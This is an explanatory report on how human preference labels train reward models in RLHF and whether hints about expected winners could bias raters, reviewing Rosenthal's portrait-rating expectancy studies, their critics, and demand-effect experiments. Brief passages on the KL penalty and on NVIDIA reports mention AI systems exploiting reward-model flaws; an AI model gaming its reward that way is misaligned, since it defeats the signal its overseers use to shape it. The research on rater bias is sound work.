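# Do instructions about expected outcomes change the human preference labels used to train reward models?

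## How do human ratings become a reward model, and where could expectations enter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it mostly on language models, the systems behind chatbots, and mostly for qualities that people notice easily but cannot write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tact. People compare or score the system's responses, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgments. The reward model then scores the far larger number of responses that the system produces during training.

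Raters may be crowd workers, contractors or employees. They follow written instructions, and each judgment they record is a preference label. In psychology experiments in the 1960s, students who expected portrait photographs to be rated high or low collected ratings that leaned in the direction they expected. If a hint about which response was likely to win had a similar effect on raters, the bias would pass into their labels, then into the reward model, and then into the AI system.

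### From a choice to a score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen and paracetamol on the same day, and the developer has two responses to compare.

- Response A: "Yes. Most adults can take both on the same day if they keep to the dose on each packet."
- Response B: "Most adults can, within the dose on each packet. Ibuprofen does not suit everyone, though. If you have had a stomach ulcer, have kidney disease or asthma, or are pregnant, ask a pharmacist first."

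Both are defensible. A is quicker to read, B is more cautious, and B comes from the developer's newer model.

A rater sees the question and both responses, usually side by side, and picks one. *PATS* (2026), a study of AI tutors, offered raters "Left", "Right" and "No preference", but discouraged the last. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), raters also marked whether each response leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, and wrote down their reasons. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), the interface has raters score each response alone, on matters such as factual grounding and safety, before they compare the two.

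A standard reward model learns only from which answer the rater chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example from a public dataset, in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The rater preferred the second answer, but the label does not show whether the name, the extra length or the advice was the reason.

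The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 1.1. The gap is 0.4, and 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)) is about 0.60, so raters should choose A about 60 times in 100. The chance of choosing the higher-scoring option rises from 50% when the scores are equal to about 88% when the gap is 2.

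Nobody observes the scores, so developers infer them from raters' choices. They adjust the reward model until it assigns the highest probability it can to those choices. (Technically, they maximise the average logarithm of the probabilities.) If 100 raters saw only the painkiller pair and 60 of them chose A, the best-fitting score gap would be ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

Few projects collect 100 labels on one pair. *PrivacyAlign* used 2 to 6 raters per training prompt, with a median of 2. The reward model therefore has to pool evidence across many pairs, using features of the text. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, a language model turns each prompt and response into a long list of numbers, the score is a weighted sum of those numbers, and the weights are fitted by logistic regression on the difference between the lists for the two responses in a pair. If raters lean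 towards cautious answers across thousands of prompts, the weights on the numbers that track caution go up, and cautious answers score higher even on prompts that no rater saw. This happens whether the lean came from the raters' own judgment or from their instructions.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the predicted choices. Similarly, a hint that made a rater like A and B more by the same amount wouldn't affect a comparison between them, although it would raise the marks if the rater scored each response out of ten. A hint that favours B in particular would affect both the comparison and the marks.

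In the last stage, developers train the AI system to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Without the penalty, the system tends to produce responses that score well because of flaws in the reward model. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs, for instance with direct preference optimization, but this still requires the same kind of label.

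### Who the raters are and what they receive

*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI companies document this work, reports that the raters in Anthropic's early RLHF research were workers in the United States with the "master" qualification on the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk, and later freelancers from Upwork. About 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's education. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic says that outside data-work platforms engage and manage the workers.

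*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a project on long research reports written by AI, gives an unusually full account of what raters receive. Its labels train a model that writes scoring rubrics, not a classic reward model, but the raters still do the usual task of reading two reports and choosing between them. The 16 raters all held at least a master's degree. The guidelines define four dimensions of quality, with good and bad signs for each, and an order of priority for when the dimensions conflict. Before starting, each rater worked through 20 practice pairs, had to match the researchers' own "gold" answers at least 80% of the time, and then had a debrief with the lead rater. Gold pairs also made up 5% of every later batch, and a rater who fell below 80% on them had to stop and retrain. Raters were paid per pair, at a rate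 above the local minimum wage for the expected reading time of 10 to 15 minutes.

Pay figures are otherwise hard to find. The tutoring study paid 120 teachers £9.00 an hour through the crowd-work site Prolific, but for an evaluation rather than reward-model training. Conditions elsewhere may be much worse. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites public reporting of high daily volumes, precarious contracts and repeated exposure to violent material in content moderation and related labelling work, but describes direct evidence about preference ranking as limited.

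In the research-report project, raters saw "Report 1" and "Report 2" in random order, without model names, which removed the most obvious kind of hint. It is harder to judge whether the gold pairs gave raters expectations. Gold pairs are meant to teach raters what the researchers mean by quality, and a rater who has to stop work after too many misses has good reason to study them. If the gold answers mostly favoured cautious responses, raters would come to expect cautious responses to win, even if the guidelines never mentioned caution. The researchers might have intended that lesson, or it might be an accident of which 20 pairs they picked.

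A hint could also change many labels, because raters often disagreed. Three raters judged each of the project's 5,651 pairs. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on only 57.8% of the pairs. With a majority vote, one rater changing their mind can flip the label on any of the other pairs.

### What human labels still do in 2026

Human labels are now one training signal among several. When a program can check the answer, developers mostly use that check instead. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's October report on two of its open models, describes a competitive-programming task in which the training system compiles the model's code, runs it against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise, so a rater's expectations can't affect the reward. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), from November, calls training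 on checkable or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage. People still contribute by creating the tasks, and the study trains on five datasets that experts built for the data company Surge AI.

AI judges now do much of the scoring for work that no program can check. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek went furthest, dropping the conventional reward model that outputs a single number. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model under training judges responses using rubrics and needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". NVIDIA also moved to generative reward models, which are language models that reason about two responses before scoring them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites evidence that they generalize better than Bradley-Terry reward models, and NVIDIA trained its own partly on public collections of human preferences. The successor to that reward model, described in *Nemotron 3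 Ultra* (2026), can compare two responses under whatever principles the developer supplies. The same report warns that models increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model as they get larger.

RLHF is still in use. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from April, it is a separate stage after training on rewards from checkers. By October, NVIDIA was running both kinds of training together, sending each response to a checker or a reward model depending on the task. NVIDIA also trained a specialist "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF, on a blend that included newly collected preference data. Several specialists were merged into the final model over two rounds, and the alignment teacher supplied 20% of the prompts in the first and 30% in the second.

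Other developers collect no new labels. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe from September, "RLHF" means training against an existing open reward model. If the preference data behind such a model were biased, every project that used the model would inherit the bias. Using fewer human labels doesn't reduce the problem either. Random errors average out over many labels, but a bias that all the raters share does not, and a judge calibrated on a few biased labels can apply that bias to everything it scores.

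### Criterion instructions and outcome expectations

Every labelling project has to tell raters something, and most of what it tells them is supposed to change the labels. The kind of instruction that matters here is narrower. Three versions for the painkiller pair show the difference:

- Neutral: "Read both responses and choose the better one."
- Criterion: "Read both responses and choose the better one. A response is better if it warns the people who could come to harm."
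- Expectation: "Read both responses and choose the better one. Our new model gives more careful answers, and it usually wins."

Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose A under the neutral wording, but only 45 do so under the criterion wording and 45 under the expectation wording. The last two sets of labels would look identical in the dataset. With the criterion wording, though, the developer asked a different question, and the raters did what they were asked, even if the criterion is open to dispute. The expectation wording keeps the original question but adds a claim about the result. Hiding the model names would do little to remove the influence of that claim, since raters could still tell which response is the careful one.

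An unsure rater could reasonably give the hint some weight, because if the new model really does win most comparisons, that is some evidence that B is better. But the developer is paying for an independent judgment of B, and a label based on the hint partly reflects the developer's own claim.

Some instructions state a criterion but can also suggest an expected outcome. The guidelines for research reports state that "longer reports are not automatically better", which is clearly a criterion, but a rater could still infer from it that the researchers expect the shorter report to win. Vague instructions make such inferences more likely. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, observes that when raters are told only that outputs should be "helpful, truthful, and harmless", they cannot tell whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. Small changes in wording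 affect which standard they apply. "Which best fits company policy?" asks for the designers' view, while "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" asks for the rater's.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the context. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This result shows how unstable some labels are. It doesn't test the effect of expectations, but it makes it more plausible that raters could use a sentence about which response is likely to win as one of those cues.

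### Three routes from an expectation to a label

The person collecting the data may unintentionally reveal the result they expect through tone of voice or a small sign of approval. Psychologists call this the experimenter expectancy effect. In the painkiller case, a project lead who believes in the new model might sit beside a trainee and look pleased whenever the trainee picks B.

The rater may also personally expect B to be better. After reading that the careful model usually wins, the rater looks for merits in B, finds them, and sincerely judges B the better response. The placebo effect is similar in that the person who holds the expectation also reports the outcome.

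A rater may instead guess what the requester wants and supply it. Psychologists call the cues behind such guesses demand characteristics. This rater may choose B while still thinking A is better, perhaps to be obliging or because disagreeing could lose them paid work.

A single sentence in a guideline can produce both sincere belief and compliance, and the label is the same either way. Assuring raters that nobody will penalise them for disagreeing should reduce compliance, but it would do little to change the labels of a rater who has come to see B as better.

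The portrait experiments tested whether expectations could affect results through the person collecting the data, so the researchers gave the expectation only to the students who ran the sessions and not to the people who looked at the photographs. A written guideline can't convey an expectation through facial expression or tone of voice, and every rater reads the same words. An expectation in a guideline therefore acts mostly through the rater's own belief or the rater's guess about what the requester wants.

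Raters can also get guidance outside the written instructions. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, its researchers answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and Coyne notes that Anthropic kept a Slack channel for hard cases. In such exchanges, someone who may well expect a particular result talks directly to the people who produce the labels.

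## What did the portrait-rating experiments find, and did the finding hold up?

The portrait experiments grew out of an awkward result in Robert Rosenthal's doctoral research in the 1950s. In *Interpersonal expectations*, Rosenthal (1993) recalls asking 108 people to judge from photographs how successful or unsuccessful strangers were, before and after a task that resembled an intelligence test. He had arranged for some of them to succeed at the task and some to fail, and he expected those who had just succeeded to see more success in others. An extra analysis, which the dissertation didn't need, showed that the people who were going to succeed had given lower ratings than the other groups before the task began. Their ratings averaged −1.52, against −0.86 for a neutral group and −1.02 for the people who were going to fail. Starting low left them more room to rise, which favoured the hypothesis.

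Rosenthal had known in advance which group each person belonged to, and suspected that his tone, manner or gestures had given them cues. Because an unplanned comparison can also show a difference by chance, the next step was to try to produce the effect deliberately, with other people collecting the data.

### The 1963 experiment

Rosenthal did this with Kermit Fode at the University of North Dakota, and in 1963 they published three such experiments in one paper. They began with photographs of faces that an earlier group had rated, on average, as neither successes nor failures. Nozick (1972) describes ten photographs in *Extraversion-Introversion and the Experimenter Bias Effect*, but Holtz reports 20 in *From Experimenter Bias Effects To the Open Science Movement*.

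Undergraduates collected the data, believing they were repeating a "well-established" finding, much as physics students do in a laboratory class. Rosenthal and Fode matched them on their grades in experimental psychology and randomly split them into two groups. They told one group that earlier studies had found an average rating of +5, and told the other that the average had been −5.

Each collector then met the photo-raters one at a time, read them standard instructions and showed them the photographs. The photo-raters were told that the task would help develop a test of empathy. They judged whether the person in each photograph had recently experienced a success or a failure, on a scale from −10 (extreme failure) to +10 (extreme success).

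Chow (1994), in *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, a critical re-examination, reports average ratings of 4.05 for collectors who expected +5 and −0.95 for those who expected −5. The 5-point difference is half the difference between the two expectations. If the photographs were neutral for these raters, the ratings shifted up by about 4 points in the first group and down by about 1 point in the second. But every collector had an expectation, so nobody knows what the ratings would have been without one.

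In their summary of the early North Dakota photograph studies in *People studying people*, Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997) say that in every study, ratings were mostly of success when collectors expected success and mostly of failure when they expected failure.

Only the collectors had heard about +5 or −5, so the averages could shift only if the collectors influenced the photo-raters or recorded the ratings incorrectly.

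### How could the collectors have moved the ratings?

Rosenthal and Fode gave the collectors a reason to want the expected result, whether or not they believed in it, by promising to pay them $2 an hour instead of $1 if their results "come out properly - as expected". Both groups had this incentive, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an expectation from the effect of money. Chow points to a second pressure, which is that a student who fails to reproduce a "well-established" finding may blame their own work, and so treat the expected average as a test of competence. In Chow's view both pressures would act through conscious decisions, whereas the experimenter expectancy effect is supposed to be unintentional.

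This seriously weakens the experiment as evidence about unconscious influence. It matters less for whether the ratings moved at all, because a collector who wanted the extra dollar still had to sway the photo-raters or falsify their answers.

Falsified or careless records would make the result much less interesting. Revelle's (2019) lecture slides, *Pitfalls in Research*, list misrecording, fudging and departures from procedure as problems separate from expectancy effects, and any of them could produce the same averages. Even people who aren't usually dishonest or careless adjust scores when they have a target in mind. *The experimenter as a source of bias*, a textbook chapter on evaluating treatments, describes a 2012 reading test in which British teachers had children read aloud a list of words and nonwords. Unusually few of the published scores fell just below the pass mark, and unusually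 many fell just above it. This pattern disappeared in 2014, when teachers no longer knew the pass mark in advance.

Several experiments tested whether the collectors' behaviour could convey the expectation independently of the record sheet. All the collectors had read out the same words, which suggested that they conveyed it through voice, face or posture. Fode (1960) had already written a master's thesis on the subject, *The effect of non-visual and non-verbal interaction of experimenter bias*. According to Rosnow and Rosenthal, putting a screen between the collector and the photo-rater halved the effect.

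John Adair and J. S. Epstein ran the most useful test, in two stages. In the first, collectors who expected high ratings obtained higher ones than collectors who expected low ratings, as in the earlier studies. Adair and Epstein recorded these collectors reading the instructions, then played the tapes to new photo-raters with no collector in the room. The new ratings shifted toward the collectors' expectations just as strongly. With no collector present to misrecord answers or smile at the right moment, the recorded voice must have been enough to produce the effect.

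The two results don't fit together perfectly, because a screen that leaves the voice intact shouldn't halve the effect if the voice alone can produce all of it. In a task about the length of tones, E. J. Zoble and R. S. Lehman found that people could pick up expectations by ear alone or by eye alone. Rosnow and Rosenthal infer that people deprived of one channel attend more closely to the other. That would explain the result with the tapes, but it makes the halving behind the screen harder to explain. It is safer to conclude that voice can be enough than to say how much of the effect comes from the voice and how much from the face.

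Collectors' own opinions of the photographs may also have influenced the ratings they obtained. In ten experiments between 1959 and 1964, 161 student collectors rated the photographs themselves during training and then collected ratings from 900 people. The collectors' own average ratings correlated at about 0.15 with the averages they obtained from others. This correlation is weak, but it appeared in a task where collectors were not supposed to influence anyone. A collector who hears "+5" and starts to see the faces as more successful could therefore pass on that opinion without thinking about the expected result.

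### The failed replications and Rosenthal's reply

Other psychologists soon tried to repeat the photograph experiment, with mixed results. Nozick reports that Shames and Adair, in 1967, and Bootzin, in 1969, found significant differences between high-expectation and low-expectation groups. Theodore X. Barber and colleagues failed to replicate the finding in all five of their attempts, which used essentially the same design. Holtz reports another failed replication, by Wessler and Strauss in 1968.

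Jacob (1968), in *The experimenter bias effect*, included the group that Rosenthal and Fode had left out, in which collectors had no expectation. The ratings again showed no expectancy effect. But Jacob also asked the photo-raters what they thought their collector expected, and their answers differed between the three groups. The photo-raters had picked up a signal but, as far as the ratings show, had not acted on it. This matters for interpreting the experiments on voice and face, because people may detect an expectation without changing their ratings.

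In the same year Barber and Maurice Silver published *Fact, Fiction, and the Experimenter Bias Effect*, a long review that attacked the research's methods. Rosenthal answered, and they replied with a second article on pitfalls in analysing and interpreting the data. The exchange continued into 1969, when Barber accused Rosenthal's side of "invalid arguments" and "post-mortem analyses". By then the dispute was partly about statistics. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time, and most of Barber's replications did not meet that threshold.

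Rosenthal replied that a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other, and that the failed replications should be combined before anyone concluded that there was no effect. For example, suppose five small studies each find a difference in the predicted direction of one standard error, the usual size of a chance error in a study of that size. None is significant alone, since chance would produce a difference at least that large in that direction about 16% of the time. Chance would produce five such results much less often, and the standard way of combining them gives a probability of about 1.3%. Rosenthal argued that the real replications, pooled in a similar way, still pointed to an effect, though Holtz notes that it was probably smaller than in the original experiments.

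The argument is sound but limited. Combining experiments doesn't correct faulty methods, and if the experiments share a flaw, combining them makes the flawed answer look more certain.

### What did 345 studies add?

Rosenthal and the statistician Donald Rubin applied this approach on a much larger scale in *Interpersonal expectancy effects* (1978), which summarised 345 experiments in eight areas, from reaction times to rats in mazes. The photograph studies belong to the area they call person perception. Rosnow and Rosenthal give the results for each area as Cohen's d, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

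| Area | Studies with a significant result in the predicted direction | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Animal learning | 73% | 1.73 |
| Psychophysical judgments | 43% | 1.05 |
| Everyday situations | 40% | 0.88 |
| Inkblot tests | 44% | 0.84 |
| Person perception | 27% | 0.55 |
| Learning and ability | 29% | 0.54 |
| Reaction time | 22% | 0.17 |
| Laboratory interviews | 38% | 0.14 |

Only 27% of the person-perception studies reached significance, which gives both sides of the dispute some support. That is far above the 5% or so that chance would produce if expectations had no effect, but it also means that anyone repeating a photograph experiment should have expected to fail. Small samples may explain much of the failure rate, since an experiment with 12 people in each of two groups would detect an effect of 0.55 only about a quarter of the time. But the percentage could be the same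 if most of the studies found no effect because there was none, and a few reported exaggerated results.

In *Interpersonal Expectancy Effects and Human Performance Research*, Harris and Rosenthal calculated a less than one in ten million chance that the 345 combined results would arise without any real effect, and wrote that the existence of expectancy effects was "no longer in serious doubt". That figure covers the whole collection, including the rat experiments, so it could be correct even if the photograph studies alone showed no effect.

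Rosenthal and Rubin also calculated that more than 65,000 unpublished studies averaging no effect would have to exist to make the combined result only borderline significant. That number is less reassuring than it looks, because the calculation assumes that the missing studies average zero effect and that the visible ones are sound. Doctoral dissertations offer a better check, because a dissertation with disappointing results is harder to hide. Their median effect was 0.38, compared with 0.82 for the other studies. In studies with specific controls for cheating or recording errors, the median was 0.48, compared with 0.70 across the eight areas. Selective publication and bad record-keeping may well have inflated the average, but on these figures they don't account for all of it.

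The rat experiments deserve particular caution. Rosenthal and Fode told students that ordinary laboratory rats were bred to be "maze-bright" or "maze-dull", and the supposedly bright ones learned faster. According to *The experimenter as a source of bias*, that study had few students and its results were not statistically robust by current standards. The chapter counts Rosenthal's account among the "zombie" effects that survive in textbooks because they make good stories, while readers have largely forgotten Barber and Silver. The chapter criticizes the rat data, which doesn't settle what happened with the photographs but does make the largest number in the table hard to rely on.

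### Chow's smiling and sad faces

Chow made a more basic objection. An experiment compares at least two conditions, but Rosenthal and Fode's collectors had only one, in which they showed neutral faces and wrote down the answers. Chow considered this measurement, and argued that a biased measurement doesn't show that expectations would bias an experiment. To test that, each collector would have to run a real comparison. Chow called such a study, an experiment on people running experiments, a "meta-experiment", and carried one out.

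Twenty third-year psychology students at the University of Wollongong in Australia served as experimenters. They first did the task themselves without being told what result to expect, so they knew that half the faces were smiling and half were sad. Chow then told seven of them that earlier investigators had found an average rating of +5, six that the average was 0, and seven that it was −5. The experimenters tested 146 first-year students in groups, reading out the instructions from the 1963 study word for word. Each group saw 48 newspaper photographs on an overhead projector for about five seconds each, with smiling and sad faces in random order.

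Smiling faces were rated much higher than sad ones, with an average of 3.32 against −0.53. The expectations did not significantly affect the overall ratings or the gap between smiling and sad faces. That gap was 4.06 points in the +5 group, 4.21 in the 0 group and 3.33 in the −5 group. Chow concluded that there was no empirical support for the experimenter expectancy effect.

The evidence is too weak to support so strong a conclusion. Chow assigned the expectations to 20 experimenters, so the main comparison is between groups of six or seven people and could easily have missed a modest effect. The conditions were also less likely to produce an effect than those of 1963. The students took part for course credit, with no bonus for the right answer, and each spoke to a whole group instead of sitting with one person. If money drove the original result, we would expect Chow's null result.

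Another problem with the gaps of 4.06, 4.21 and 3.33 is that Chow treated a change in the gap as a necessary sign of the expectancy effect, although the students had heard only what the overall average would be, not how far apart the ratings of smiling and sad faces would be. Suppose that, left alone, people would rate smiling faces at +3 and sad faces at −1. An experimenter who nudges every rating up by 2 points gets +5 and +1, which biases both averages but leaves the gap at 4. The stable gap is therefore weak evidence against an effect of expectations about averages. Chow's other result, the lack of a significant shift in the overall ratings, is more relevant.

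Rosenthal had made the same distinction years before, in a passage Chow quotes: "Experimenter effects on means do not necessarily imply effects on mean differences." Most psychology experiments measure the difference between two conditions, so an experimenter who raises everyone's answers slightly doesn't change the result if the increase is the same in both. The portrait experiments bear directly on the less common case, in which the average itself is the result. Scoring single AI responses out of ten is an example of that case, so Chow's objection does little to make the 1963 result less relevant to it.

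A comparison between two groups can still be biased when the expectation is about the difference between them. The best-known evidence comes from a school study by Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson, a principal in South San Francisco. They gave all the pupils in 18 classrooms a test and told each teacher that certain children would show surprising intellectual gains. Those children, about 20% of the class, had been picked at random. Eight months later, Rosenthal reports, they had gained 0.30 standard deviations more on the test than their classmates. Each teacher taught both groups, so a general lift for the whole class can't explain the result. Chow rejects teacher studies as evidence about experimenters, with some reason, since a teacher has most of a year to give favoured pupils more time and harder material, while someone collecting photograph ratings has a few minutes. The school study makes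 it plausible that an expectation can open a gap between two groups, but it doesn't show that a hint could do so in a photograph task.

Chow, who had been sceptical of the effect from the start, found no effect, but also noted that a believer could attribute this result to the sceptic's expectations and count it as support for the theory. Researchers' expectations could also explain the positive results. Harris and Rosenthal warn that the first studies of a new technique usually come from its creators or proponents, whose hopes may influence what they find, and research on expectancy effects began that way. A theory that fits any outcome isn't testable, and Chow blamed this theory's vagueness, because nobody had specified how the effect worked well enough to say when it should fail to appear.

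### Does the effect need ambiguous pictures?

Chow considered and rejected one possible defense of Rosenthal and Fode, that Chow's pictures were too easy to rate. A smile is a strong clue to success, but a neutral face gives a photo-rater little to go on, so a faint signal from the collector might determine the rating. Chow argued that the effect's supporters had never made ambiguity part of its definition and had presented the effect as a weakness of experiments in general, so it should appear with clear pictures too.

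That answer is evidence against the claim that expectations contaminate every experiment. It doesn't address the narrower claim that they matter when people are unsure, because Chow's study contained no neutral faces. A direct test would give the same collectors both neutral and obvious faces and check whether the expected average shifted ratings of the neutral faces more.

The 345 studies are only a rough guide to whether expectations have larger effects when the material is more ambiguous. The average effect was 0.84 for inkblots, which are extremely ambiguous, and 0.17 for reaction times, which leave little room for interpretation. But laboratory interviews, which one would expect to be fairly open to influence, had the smallest effect of all, and rats in mazes, where the measurements are comparatively objective, had the largest. The areas also differ in many other ways, including the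 kind of contact and the quality of the studies.

The failed replications also suggest that ambiguity, even if it contributes, isn't enough by itself to produce the effect. Barber and Jacob followed Rosenthal's basic design, including the neutral photographs, and the effect still didn't appear.

Classroom research gives some support to a related idea, that expectations have less effect on people who already have other information. Stephen Raudenbush and Anthony Bryk compared 18 randomised repetitions of the school experiment. According to Rosnow and Rosenthal, the effect was less likely where teachers had contact with the pupils before hearing the prediction, perhaps because they had already formed their own impressions. The position of someone rating a photo of an obvious smile is roughly similar, since the smile gives them information besides the expectation.

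### How large is it, and under what conditions?

The 1963 experiment is a poor guide to the size of the expectancy effect. If the 5-point gap that Chow reports matched the average effect of 0.55 standard deviations, the standard deviation would be about 9 points. That is almost impossible on a scale from −10 to +10, because nearly every score would have to be close to one end or the other. Either the 1963 result was far larger than the typical one, or something besides expectation, such as the promised dollar, helped to produce it.

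For photograph studies, 0.55 is a better starting point, though it is probably still too high if unpublished failures and recording errors inflated it. At that size, a randomly chosen rater whose collector expected high ratings would give a higher average than a randomly chosen rater from the other group about 65 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. Nozick explains that most studies compared collectors who expected one result with collectors who expected the opposite. If the two expectations had equally strong effects, each would shift ratings from neutral by only half as much, about 0.27. A developer who hints that the new model usually wins creates an expectation in only one direction, so the smaller number is the closer analogy, if the photograph studies are any guide at all.

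The expectations of the people collecting the ratings probably did sometimes change how raters judged the photos. Adair and Epstein's results with tapes are hard to explain by answers being written down wrongly, and the share of significant results is well above what chance would produce. But the evidence doesn't justify expecting the effect in any given study or treating Rosenthal and Fode's averages as its normal size.

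The experimenter's status seems to have mattered. Nozick cites a summary by Rosenthal in which high-status experimenters were four times as likely as low-status ones to influence the people they tested. Two studies from 1970 and 1971 also suggested that people go along with an experimenter's hypothesis more readily when the experimenter has influence over their future. The evidence on contact is more direct than the evidence on status, since the screen weakened the effect and the recorded voices preserved it.

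## If raters themselves are told what to expect, do their ratings move?

Raters of AI responses can themselves read a hint about what to expect, unlike the photo-raters in the portrait experiments. Psychologists have studied that situation since around 1960 because they worried that volunteers were working out an experiment's purpose and then producing the expected result.

### Why would anyone supply the expected answer?

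The idea grew out of research on hypnosis. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, describes a search for a task so dull that people who weren't hypnotised would refuse to do it. The experimenter gave volunteers about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and told them to keep working. They were still working five and a half hours later, when the experimenter gave up. In a second version, the volunteers had instructions on cards to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next, and they still continued for several hours. Afterwards, they said they had thought it was an endurance test or something similar.

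These were informal trials with three or four people in each group, so they don't show how common such obedience is. Orne thought volunteers obeyed because they wanted the study to succeed, and noted that they often ask at the end whether they have ruined it. A "good subject", in his phrase, works out the hypothesis and behaves in a way that supports it. The cues that make this possible are called demand characteristics, and Orne counted almost everything among them, including campus rumours, the recruitment notice and the procedure itself. For example, someone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the researchers expect a change. Orne didn't regard such behaviour as faking, and thought most of it happened without the volunteer's awareness.

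He also suspected that cues work best when they are clear but not obvious. A person who becomes fully aware of the hoped-for answer may "lean over backwards to be honest" and err in the opposite direction. Orne compares this to a 1961 report by Rosenthal, in which paying experimenters for good results markedly reduced their bias. That finding counts against the theory that the promised dollar produced the 1963 portrait result.

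Later researchers proposed motives that have less to do with helping science. People may want to look competent, which psychologists call evaluation apprehension, and so give the answer they think a sensible person would give. They may also want to make sure they get paid. On Mechanical Turk, requesters can reject work, and workers with low approval rates lose access to later jobs. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, cite a 2012 warning that these workers might be especially prone to guess what a researcher intends and act on it. They also cite older descriptions of people who do the opposite of what the researcher wants, and of people who don't care.

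An unsure rater may also take the hint as evidence of which answer is better, even without wanting to please anyone or fearing for their pay. Most of the experiments below almost entirely exclude this motive because they measure people's own preferences, such as how much money they would like to give away or which newspaper they would like to read. People learn little about these preferences from hearing what researchers expect.

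### What happens when researchers state the result they hope for?

The largest direct test comes from economics. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, about 16,000 from Mechanical Turk and the rest from a panel chosen to resemble the US population. Each participant did one of 11 standard tasks, such as the dictator game, in which one person receives money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say.

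The researchers added a sentence to the instructions. The weak version stated an expectation, such as "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will invest more" than they normally would. Other participants read the same sentence with "less". The strong version was a request: "You will do us a favor if you give more" than you normally would, or less. The measured effect is the gap between the "more" group and the "less" group, in standard deviations. These are the gaps for the weak version, among Mechanical Turk workers playing for real money:

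| Task | Gap between "more" and "less" groups |
|---|---|
| Pressing keys for 10 minutes, score doesn't affect pay | −0.06 |
| Splitting money between sooner and later | 0.01 |
| Lying game | 0.04 |
| Trust game, first player | 0.08 |
| Pressing keys for 10 minutes, paid by score | 0.08 |
| Investing at known odds | 0.16 |
| Ultimatum game, first player | 0.16 |
| Investing at unknown odds | 0.17 |
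| Dictator game | 0.24 |
| Ultimatum game, second player | 0.28 |
| Trust game, second player | 0.29 |

The weak hint produced an average gap of 0.13, and only the three largest gaps are clearly distinguishable from chance. The strong hint produced an average gap of 0.6, with a range of 0.23 to 1.06. In the dictator game, people who read the weak hint to give less gave 17% less than those who read the weak hint to give more. With the strong hint, the difference was 42%.

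After the task, de Quidt and colleagues asked participants what result they thought the researchers wanted. The weak and strong wordings had shifted these guesses by similar amounts, so people seem to have understood both hints about equally well but felt less reason to act on the weak one. A guideline that says the new model usually wins states an expectation, like the weak wording. "Please help us show that the new model is better" would be a request, like the strong wording, and on this evidence would be far more likely to bias ratings.

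Opposite hints can have unequal effects. In the dictator game, people who saw no hint gave 31.3% of the money, those told to expect less giving gave 31.8%, and those told to expect more gave 38.2%. In the investment game with known odds, only the "less" hint had a clear effect. Nobody predicted which hint would have the larger effect in each game, so it would be hard to predict for a labelling task.

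In a follow-up, people played the same game twice, first without a hint and then with a strong one. About 65% changed their answer in the requested direction, 30% didn't change it, and 5% moved it in the opposite direction. For the key-pressing task, the researchers estimated that participants' desire to please them raised effort about as much as increasing the pay from 1 cent to 1.2 cents per 100 points.

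### Why did political scientists find almost nothing?

Mummolo and Peterson ran five surveys with more than 12,000 people, recruited through Mechanical Turk and the survey company Qualtrics. They repeated five well-known political science experiments and told some respondents the hypothesis in advance. In one, people read about either an unlucky or a lazy welfare recipient and said whether they wanted to restrict welfare access. Another tested whether support for attacking a country developing nuclear weapons depended on whether the country was a democracy. A third tested whether support for a white supremacist rally depended on whether the news story stressed free speech.

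In the experiment most like preference rating, respondents saw two news items side by side, each with a headline and a source (Fox News, MSNBC or USA Today), and picked the one they would rather read. In one version, some of them first read that the researchers expected people to choose sources known to favour their own party, because people look for information that fits their views. Others read that the researchers expected people to choose sources critical of their party, because people try to be open-minded.

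Telling participants the hypothesis did not reliably change their responses in any of the experiments. The only hint of an effect was in the first news survey, where participants who were told the hypothesis were slightly less likely to confirm it. Orne might have interpreted this as overcorrecting to avoid bias, but it didn't happen again in the second survey.

The researchers then told some respondents the hypothesis and offered them an extra $0.25 if their answers supported it. Among Mechanical Turk workers, this raised the effect of democracy on support for an attack by 14 percentage points, and the effect in the welfare experiment by 5 points, a borderline result. It had no detectable effect in the Qualtrics samples, which included a repeat of the news experiment with 2,374 people who identified with a party.

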